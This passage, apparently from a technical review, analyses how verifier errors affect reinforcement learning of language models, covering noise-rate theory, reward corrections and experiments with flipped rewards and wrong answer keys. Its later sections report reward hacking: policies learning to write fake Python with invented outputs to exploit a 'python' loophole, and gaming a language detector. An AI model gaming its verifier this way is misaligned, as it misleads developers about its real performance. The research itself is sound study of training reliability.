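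| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Time to reach 25% wrong | 10% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only accepts wrong answers by mistake | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Makes both mistakes equally often | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 14 |
| Only rejects correct answers by mistake | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 16 |

Twice the steps is a fair estimate for a modest improvement, but it is far too low for a policy that has to become very reliable. With a fixed number of steps, slower learning also leaves the policy with more errors. When training with a perfect verifier has reduced the error to 1%, training with the verifier in the middle row has reduced it only to about 6%.

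The division by σ causes this. When nearly all answers are correct, a perfect verifier gives nearly all of them the same reward, so σ is tiny and dividing by it greatly magnifies the penalty on the rare wrong answer. A verifier that rejects a quarter of the correct answers keeps σ large, and most of its penalties fall on correct answers.

However, the table assumes very large groups. In a group of G answers, no advantage can be larger than √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for eight answers, so a perfect verifier can't magnify rare errors without limit. In the same calculation for groups of eight, the extra training needed levels off at 2.0, 2.6 and 2.9 times for the three verifiers. Rad and colleagues' factor of two is therefore more accurate for ordinary groups than their late-time formulas suggest.

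On hard questions, the order reverses, and false acceptances slow learning more than false rejections do. If the policy is wrong 90% of the time, it learns at 69% of the speed it would with a perfect verifier when the verifier only makes false rejections, and at 30% when it only makes false acceptances. Correct answers are rare on such questions, so they stand out only if the verifier doesn't also reward many wrong ones. This may be why false acceptances did more damage than false rejections in Rad and colleagues' own training runs, which started from a policy that solved about 13% of its problems. The paper cites its late-time formulas in support of that finding, but they imply that false rejections do more damage.

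A penalty for drifting away from the reference model can change the outcome itself. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, the reward pulls it away, and the policy settles where the two balance. Noise weakens the pull of the reward. Rad and colleagues' analysis includes such a balance point, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors always lower the accuracy at which the policy settles. In their model, that accuracy, s, satisfies

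$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the accuracy of the reference model, β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the balance point. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and β = 1. Under a perfect verifier the policy settles at 68%, and under the verifier in the middle row of the table it settles at 41%. At β = 0.1, both figures exceed 99.9%. In this model, then, the loss is serious only when the penalty is strong.

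*Rate or Fate?* also predicts that more compute can make up for noise, and *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this directly. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic, with controlled rates of false acceptance and false rejection, and varied the number of answers sampled per question. The accuracy gap caused by noise persisted even when the number of samples grew substantially. This counts against Rad and colleagues' expectation that either more samples or more steps would help. It is weaker evidence against their equation, in which more samples per question mainly reduce random fluctuation. Training for many more steps would test the equation more fairly.

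### What the derivation takes for granted

GRPO compares answers to the same question, so J has to be positive on every question, not just on average. Suppose a verifier has J = 0.9 on nine tenths of the questions and J = −0.5 on the rest. Its average J is 0.76, yet in this model the policy ends up always wrong on the remaining tenth. An answer key with some wrong entries creates this situation. A real policy uses the same parameters for all questions, so what it learns on questions where J is positive may partly offset the damage, but this model cannot represent that effect.

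The derivation also assumes that errors within a group are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) treats such a correlation as a loss of effective sample size, as Kohli did for panels of judges. By the same formula, eight verdicts with a correlation of 0.53 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. For example, a checker that can't parse a certain notation will tend to reject every correct answer to a question that calls for it, so sampling more answers to that question won't average the mistake away.

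Rad and colleagues allow the verifier's error rates to drift during training, and the equation then gives the direction of learning at each moment. If J falls from 0.6 to below zero, the policy will first improve and then get worse. But their prediction about where training ends up requires J to stay positive throughout.

Finally, the policy must already produce some correct answers. At p = 1 there are none to reward, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero and the policy does not improve even with a perfect verifier. Progress is also slow near that point. With a perfect verifier, a policy takes 3.7 times as long to go from 1% correct to 50% as from 10% to 50%.

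In an extension of the model, the policy has several correct and several incorrect methods. The correct method that was most likely at the start displaces the other correct ones, while the incorrect methods become more equally likely. This happens with any positive J, so some loss of variety in a policy's answers does not show that its verifier was bad.

### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, it seems natural to adjust the rewards for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do so. The backward correction is the reward version of Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss. It replaces each reward r with

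$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the reward becomes 1.17 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection. Correct answers then receive 1 on average and wrong ones receive 0, as they would from a perfect verifier. As with the corrected loss, a small J makes the values extreme. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, they are 5.5 and −4.5.

Cai and colleagues' forward correction requires only the false rejection rate, 1 − TPR. It gives accepted answers a weight of 1 − TPR and rejected answers a weight of −TPR, so that the expected update points in the same direction as it would with true rewards. With a TPR of 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for correct answers and FPR − 0.9, or −J, for wrong ones. The expected update therefore pushes only against wrong answers, for any FPR below the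 TPR.

This version never divides by J, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that it stayed stable under heavier noise. Both corrections beat uncorrected training in their mathematics experiments, and the forward one converged faster. To estimate the rate of false rejections during training, they had a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of this second overseer.

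A correction that uses only the verdict and fixed error rates can only shift and rescale the reward, because a verdict has just two values. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalization cancels both changes, so their method also replaces the standard deviation in GRPO with an estimate of what it would be under true rewards. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every update from the reward by 1/J. If the error rates are the same for all questions, this is equivalent to a higher learning rate with a relatively weaker penalty for drift.

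El Mansouri and colleagues report that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school arithmetic, with AceMath-7B-RM as its reward model, reached 59.2% with the correction and 52.5% without it. Another comparison makes it doubtful that such gains come purely from removing bias. In a test with simulated random errors, the same Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected rewards but only 65.7% with perfect ones. If the correction only removed the effect of errors, it should not beat having no errors. The researchers suggest that it may also act as regularization, but a better step size could produce the same result.

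The other result comes from a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Shifting and rescaling the rewards without changing the normalization should have had no effect, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. Chance variation between runs probably caused the drop. If so, that variation is larger than the 2.7 points the full method gained over uncorrected training in that comparison.

Estimating the error rates takes gold labels, and the worst verifiers need the most. To estimate J to within a relative error δ with probability 1 − α, El Mansouri and colleagues' bound asks for

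$$m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\ln\frac{4}{\alpha}$$

correct answers and as many wrong ones. For an estimate within 10% at 95% confidence, that is about 2,400 of each at J = 0.6 and about 88,000 of each at J = 0.1. They used 747 of each, and made the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. A reward model may catch such alterations more easily than the mistakes a policy makes by itself, in which case the measured FPR is too low.

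Despite these objections, the labels still have one valuable use. They show the sign of J, and so whether to reverse the verdicts.

Fixed error rates can't describe systematic errors. For these, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes checking a random share of the accepted answers (100%, 50% or 25% in the experiments) against correctness labels throughout training. The method uses these labels to estimate which change to the policy would produce more wrongly accepted answers, then subtracts that direction from the GRPO update. One version first removes the part of the correction that would also lower the overall acceptance rate. Unlike a correction based on fixed rates, this one can change the direction of learning, but it requires a continuing supply of the correctness labels that an automated overseer is supposed to replace.

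### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Researchers usually evaluate reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that no level of ranking accuracy guarantees learning at a useful speed, because accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. They measure this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy is likely to give. If those answers all score about the same, the gradient of the expected reward is close to zero and training is slow.

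Their first theorem concerns the time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount. If V is the average reward variance at the start of training, this time grows at least in proportion to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

A reward model that always gives correct answers 0.51 and wrong answers 0.50 ranks them perfectly. But for a policy that is right half the time, the reward variance V is 0.000025, compared with 0.25 for rewards of 1 and 0. The lower bound on training time is therefore about 22 times as high, and the actual time may be higher still.

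A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. An example makes this plausible. Out of 1,000 possible answers, the inaccurate model puts the best answer first and ranks the other 999 in exactly the reverse of their true order, so it is right on only 0.2% of pairs. But if it scores the best answer far above all the others, training clearly favors that answer, and the mistakes only affect the ranking of answers that the policy will soon stop giving.

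This second proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. GRPO's normalization also reduces the problem, since it makes scores of 0.51 and 0.50 equivalent to 1 and 0, but it magnifies meaningless small differences as much as meaningful ones. Razin and colleagues still found the predicted effects in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training with a higher-variance reward model even produced a better policy than training with the true reward.

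Reward variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. If a reward model can only tell fluent text from broken text, a clumsy policy can learn a lot from it, but a fluent policy can learn almost nothing. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that different starting policies need different reward models. So no minimum accuracy for reward models can be set without reference to the policy, even when the aim is only to learn at a reasonable speed.

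### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which individual errors in a reward do damage. They analyse a simplified policy that has a single question and an adjustable score for each possible answer, where a higher score makes an answer more likely. If the answers have unrelated features, training changes the score of answer y at the rate

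$$\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives the answer and A(y) is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. An error can therefore have a large immediate effect only on an answer that the policy already tends to give. The table sets out the resulting classification.

| Error in the reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can end at the bad answer |
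| A bad answer that is more likely than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | Training pushes the answer down |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | The answer barely affects the updates |
| A mediocre answer that is more likely than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial | The policy avoids stalling on it |

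The beneficial case is the surprising one. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is then −0.62, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one 1.42. But the policy gives the best answer so rarely that training pushes it more than 17 times as strongly toward the mediocre one. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer then has an advantage of only 0.2 and a tiny probability, so training barely moves the policy toward it.

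Now suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The best answer is then the only one with a positive advantage, so the policy moves directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability shrinks. The result depends on how similar the answers are. If learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely, the mediocre answer may not be an obstacle.

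Partial credit raises the same problem in practice. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the theory doesn't provide a simple rule for designing rewards. It also doesn't yet provide a reliable way to choose a reward model, since a version of ranking accuracy that ignores errors that are probably harmless still predicted training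 results only weakly across 13 reward models.

The guarantee for errors on rare answers holds only for a limited training time. Two rewards lead to nearly the same policy if they differ only on answers whose initial probability is below a threshold, but this threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. With answer features of length 1 and the largest possible error in the reward, keeping the two policies within 1% of each other for one unit of the theory's time requires an initial probability below about 1 in 2 million. For two units, it must be below about 1 in 50 billion. Rare errors may well stay harmless for longer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

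Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and that it accepts a wrong answer exactly when it contains a certain phrase. Its initial J is 0.85, far above the boundary. But a wrong answer with the phrase always earns 1, while a correct answer earns 0.9 on average, so a policy earns the most reward by always giving wrong answers with the phrase. Shang and colleagues' theorem also implies some protection here, with the correct answer in place of the mediocre one, because a policy that rarely uses the phrase can stall on correct answers for a very long time. How long depends on how often the policy uses the phrase at the start, which a developer can't infer from J or accuracy.

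## Experiments with randomly wrong rewards and wrong answer keys

Researchers can test these predictions by taking a verifier they trust, such as a set of unit tests for a program, and corrupting its verdicts at a known rate during training. They then use the uncorrupted verifier to measure what the policy learned. In some experiments, each verdict has an independent chance of being wrong. In others, the answer key contains errors, so the same error recurs every time the affected question comes up.

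### Training on both sides of J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They trained it on 10,239 problems and tested it on 594 others. After running the unit tests on each sampled program, they flipped the result at random, with one probability for correct programs and another for wrong ones. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight programs per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

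The table's last column is a rough calculation from the equation. It shows the initial speed of learning in groups of eight for a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, scaled so that the clean run matches.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training | Change in points | Change the equation implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | +8.0 |
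| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | +4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 | −0.7 |

For J of zero or more, the equation correctly predicts the order and approximate size of the gains, which is impressive for a model with a single variable. Below zero, it correctly predicts only the direction. It predicts that a verifier this close to J = 0 would lower the policy's score by less than a point, but the policy lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the length limit was responsible. Their software gave zero reward to any answer that was cut off, so if the failing policy wrote longer and longer programs, the true J would have dropped well below −0.1. With only one setting below zero, the experiment can't show how quickly a slightly misleading verifier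 harms the policy.

The runs were also too short to test the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning. After two passes through the data, all the policies with a positive J were still behind the one trained without noise. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, sampling more answers per question failed to close the gap, and the benefit of extra samples diminished sharply.

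That study also found that false rejections lowered accuracy faster than false acceptances did, the opposite of Rad and colleagues' result. Both findings may be right, because the equation implies that false acceptances do more harm on hard problems and false rejections do more on easier ones. The compute study used school arithmetic, which is much easier for small models than Rad and colleagues' programming problems.

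### How much random noise a policy tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran the most detailed sweep of noise rates. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, and used another 90 for validation. The model's score was the average share of tests passed, with a deduction for answers that contained no code block, and it started at 48.7 out of 100.

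For each group of 16 programs written for a problem, a random draw determined whether to invert every test result in the group. The table shows averages of measurements at steps 239 and 259, late in training, over three to six runs per setting.

| Groups inverted | J | Late score | Difference from clean training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 89.0 | | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 88.2 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
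| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 35.5 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The loss stays below 1 point through 20% noise, reaches about 2 points at 30% and then grows quickly. But the intervals are wide, and at 20% noise the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost 3 points to a small gain. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so a different set could give different results. Plesner and colleagues therefore say their figures do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

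At 50% noise, the test results carry no information, but the noise never affected the deduction for a missing code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers. This may be why these runs reached an average best score of 59.9, well above the untrained model, before many of the gains disappeared. The standard deviation of their late scores was almost as large as the average.

Noise at 40% seems to have made the policy less reliable without narrowing the range of problems it could solve. At the best checkpoints, the policy trained with noise wrote a fully correct program on the first try 75.6% of the time, compared with 81.4% after clean training. With 16 tries, both policies solved 89.4% of the problems. These figures come from only two runs per setting.

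A small check outside programming gave similar results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% noise and 60.3% with 30% noise. Each figure is the best checkpoint of a single run, and clean rewards added only six points, so any harm from noise would be hard to detect.

### Whole groups and single answers

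The sweep used an unusually mild form of noise. The test results for each problem form a grid with a row for each of 16 programs and a column for each of three tests. Plesner and colleagues compared flipping the whole grid, a column, a row or a single cell, each at a rate of 10%, on Qwen3 8B and on GLM4 9B, a model from another developer.

| What flips together | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
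|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for a problem | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All three results for one program | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Each result separately | 85.2 | 86.4 |

In every noisy setting, each test result has a 10% chance of being wrong, so J is always 0.8. But errors shared by the whole group harm training less than errors that affect only some of its programs. Both models show this pattern, though the exact differences are uncertain because most of the comparisons use only one or two runs.

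GRPO's normalization explains much of this. Inverting a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage of an answer is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

where A is its advantage under clean rewards. At p = 0.1, the policy gets the right push nine times out of ten and exactly the opposite push the tenth time, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. The comparisons between answers survive intact, apart from their sign.

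Flipping the rewards of individual programs distorts those comparisons. Suppose 15 of the 16 programs are correct and each gets a reward of 1 or 0. With clean rewards, the wrong program has an advantage of −3.87. If all 16 rewards flip together 10% of the time, its average advantage is −3.10. If each reward flips separately 10% of the time, the average is only −2.28, because one or two correct programs usually lose their reward too, so the wrong program is no longer the only one with a reward of 0.

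Flipping each reward separately also creates updates where there should be none. When all 16 programs are correct, their clean rewards are identical, so GRPO does not update the policy. Inverting the whole group keeps the rewards identical. With separate flips at 10%, the rewards differ in 81% of such groups, and GRPO then steers the policy away from the correct programs whose rewards were flipped. These updates cancel out on average, but they add noise, and they become more frequent as the policy improves because more groups are entirely correct.

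Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up, so a group inverted on one pass through the data was probably right on the next. The mistakes averaged out over time even though they didn't within the group. This explains the apparent conflict with the previous section's warning that correlated errors within a group are harder to average away.

The same design prevented a meaningful comparison of false acceptances with false rejections. For each group, Plesner and colleagues made two independent random draws, one to decide whether to reject all correct results and the other to decide whether to accept all wrong ones. If only one happens, all the rewards in the group become equal and there is no update, and if both happen, all the rewards are inverted. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the learning signal unchanged, and any difference between the swapped runs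 is due to chance. Gupta and Joshi cite the study for the advice to favour precision in a verifier, but Plesner and colleagues say in the revised paper that the experiment can't support a general preference.

### Larger noise and larger losses

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) appears to show even greater tolerance. With 40% of the rewards flipped during training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% under clean rewards. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing. According to Gupta and Joshi, the flips applied to whole questions, and the training used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing answers within a group.

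The rise from 5% to 72% is a poor measure of the noisy rewards' value, however. Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for stock phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers, and its best accuracy was over 70%. Shao and colleagues, using a different set-up, measured the same untrained model at 41.6% on MATH-500. Most of the gain therefore probably came from getting the model to reason and answer in the expected way. Checking correctness added at most about 5 points beyond the phrase reward, so a loss of 3 points to noise is a large share of that contribution.

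Other models tolerated much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The model itself may have contributed to the collapse, because it can deteriorate under reinforcement learning even without errors in the rewards. When Plesner and colleagues trained it on programming with clean rewards, its score peaked at 65.8 and then fell to 50.5.

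Gupta and Joshi's survey also includes much larger losses from random errors. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drift, both of which in theory make noise more harmful. They also lacked GRPO's clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a noise rate tolerable in one training recipe will be tolerable in another.

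Cai and colleagues found that uncorrected reward errors lowered performance on mathematics and on other tasks. When their checker rejected correct answers because of their format, a policy scored 20.4 with uncorrected rewards and 31.2 with the forward correction. Such errors are systematic rather than random, but the gap shows how much false rejections alone can hurt training. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities that the training didn't target, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Experiments that measure only the trained task would miss this harm.

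### Answer keys made of the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang object that flipping rewards at random on each check is a poor model of most real verifiers. A program that compares answers with a key gives the same verdict every time it checks a given answer. If the key is wrong, J is zero or negative on that question, and longer training can't average out the error.

Shao and colleagues built a wrong answer key from the policy's own mistakes. They had the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer each training question 64 times and used its most common answer as the label. They then kept only the questions for which that label was wrong, and rewarded the policy for matching it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points, only 5 points less than with correct labels.

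Researchers have suggested two reasons why training with wrong answer keys can still help. First, many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so rewarding them still encourages mostly sound reasoning. Second, the policy can earn a reward only by finishing its solution and stating an answer that the checker can read, so it learns the format even from a wrong key.

Zhu and Kang suspected a simpler reason, that many of the "wrong" labels were right. They inspected 20 of these labels and found 8 correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program did not recognize the same answer written in a different notation.

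To remove the correct labels, the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each question and used a program to compare the labels with these lists. GPT-5 then checked the labels that still appeared wrong. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised the instructions to GPT-5 until a final sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. They removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 questions.

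A policy trained on the remaining labels did no better than one rewarded only for format. It did much worse than one trained on correct labels, scoring 9.0 points lower on MATH-500.

The wrong answers in the key were easy to match because the policy was already most likely to give them. Average reward during training was about 2.5 times as high as with the correct key. Accuracy peaked around step 200 and then declined, while training with the correct key kept improving the policy until about step 600. A developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the run with the wrong key.

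Zhu and Kang also gave each question a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer. The resulting policy scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, even though they stopped training early. Shao and colleagues' coin-flip rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, but a coin flip rewards correct and wrong answers equally often, whereas a random key rejects almost every answer. Most groups therefore produce no update, and the remaining updates come from answers that happened to match the key. In a group of 16, a single match has an advantage of +3.87. Nearly all of these matches are wrong answers, so the policy learns mainly from wrong answers that were rewarded by chance, which probably explains the lower scores.

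### Keys that are only partly wrong

In practice, answer keys are rarely entirely wrong. When Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong labels, the average loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. They conclude that no level of noise is safe. The steady trend supports them, but tests of this size can't establish a 1.5-point loss on its own, since the standard error on MATH-500 alone is nearly 2 points.

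Zhu and Kang then tried five modified training algorithms with half the labels wrong, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and Cai and colleagues' forward correction. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels. The forward correction failed even though they gave it the true noise rate. This fits the theory, since a single error rate can't distinguish questions with a reliable key from those where the key rewards a mistake.

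To study errors made by people, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a data set for translating plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They checked 600 randomly chosen training examples by hand, with one researcher proposing corrections and another verifying them, and found errors in 372 (62%). They then trained five models on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separate set that others had already corrected.

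The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The forward correction again gave no consistent benefit. These results are especially informative because the models ranged from 32 to 685 billion parameters and came from several developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta. They show that training on the original examples, with their errors, led to lower scores than training on clean data, but not that it made any model worse than it was before training.

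### Why the studies disagree

The same noise rate means different things in different experiments. The table compares results at 50%.

| Study | What 50% noise means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Each verdict on a program is a coin flip | 0.6 points above the untrained model |
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards for a question flip half the time | No learning |
| Plesner and colleagues | All test results for a problem flip half the time | 53.5 points below clean training |
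| Shao and colleagues | Each reward is a coin flip | 21.4 points above the untrained model |
| Zhu and Kang | Half the questions have a wrong key | About 3 to 7 points below clean training |

Coin-flip verdicts have J = 0 on every question, whereas an answer key that is wrong on half the questions still has J = 1 on the rest. Suppose a third of the policy's wrong answers to the incorrectly keyed questions match the key. J is then about −0.33 on those questions, and the average over all questions is 0.33. What the policy learns from the correctly keyed questions can then carry over to new problems.

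Wrong answer keys and randomly flipped rewards therefore harm training in different ways. At high error rates, wrong keys do much less damage. Inverting every reward would train a policy to be wrong, whereas a policy trained on a completely wrong key still beat the untrained model on first-attempt accuracy. At low error rates, wrong keys have the disadvantage that more training doesn't remove the error. The experiments so far are too imprecise to show which does more damage at a 10% error rate.

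Contamination explains only part of the gap between Shao and colleagues' results and Zhu and Kang's. The reported loss from wrong keys on MATH-500 was 5 points in one study and 9 in the other, a difference of 4. In Zhu and Kang's results, the loss grows by about 0.9 points for each additional 10% of wrong labels. If 16.4% of the labels in the earlier data set were correct, that should have improved the result by only about 1.5 points.

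Training length may explain some of the rest. Shao and colleagues reported results after 300 steps, while Zhu and Kang trained for about 600, long after their policy had begun to decline. The choice of checkpoint matters even more for the comparison with format-only rewards. After 300 steps, Shao and colleagues' model trained on the wrong key scored 10.3 points higher than the one trained on the format reward. At step 150 in the same experiment, the scores were 73.6% and 71.4%, close to the near-tie that Zhu and Kang found.

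Shao and colleagues compared their results mainly with the untrained model, which matters to a developer who has no better labels. Zhu and Kang compared theirs with training on clean data, which matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for corrected labels.

The choice of model complicates all comparisons with untrained models. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 61% when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Almost any reward made it write code more often, and coin-flip rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to about 96%. Shao and colleagues produced much of the improvement without training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama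 and OLMo models.

Memorization may have added to the effect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results are also consistent with memorization. On the 2024 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, wrong keys and coin flips each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, correct labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

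## Experiments with errors that follow a pattern

A policy can't learn to provoke random errors, and it can match a wrong answer key only one question at a time. But some verifier errors depend on a feature that the policy can put into any answer, such as a word or a format. Egashira and colleagues studied these errors by adding one deliberate flaw at a time to a correct verifier. One version accepted every correct answer but also any wrong answer that contained the word "python".

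The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so they could track the policy's true accuracy and the verifier's error rates throughout training. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four answers per question, and never repeated a question.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Each run with a faulty verifier followed one of three courses. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly than with a correct verifier but ends at a similar accuracy. In a plateau, it improves and then gets stuck at a lower accuracy. In a collapse, its accuracy falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model solved on the first try.

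| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| Correct verifier | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects answers with a common equation marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Rejects answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delay |
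| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm. A policy could still earn a reward only by being right, so it learned to give right answers in a form that the verifier accepted. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so its J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating words. Both then got better at arithmetic, though later than usual. A policy can adapt this way only if the verifier accepts some form of correct answer. If the verifier rejects every answer on a topic, the policy can't learn from questions on that topic.

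Systematic false acceptances usually lowered the final accuracy. When the verifier accepted near misses, the FPR rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from. It changed little, because aiming close to the correct answer doesn't undo the ability to calculate. The "python" verifier did far more damage. Policies trained with it learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. In one example, the model answered the sum above with −33.054 instead of 79.637.

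The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. A verifier that accepted wrong answers of a certain length mostly caused only a delay, apparently because the policies had difficulty producing answers of that length.

The loosest standard for a competent verifier is that training with it produces a model that does better than the untrained one. By that standard, the plateau verifiers were competent enough and the "python" verifier was not. But the comparison depends on how the untrained model generates its answers. The figures in the table come from sampling at temperature 1, as in training. At temperature 0.6, which keeps a model closer to its most likely words, the untrained Qwen solved 53.3% of the sums. Training with the "Certainly" verifier gained only 11 points over that figure.

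### Conditional advantage

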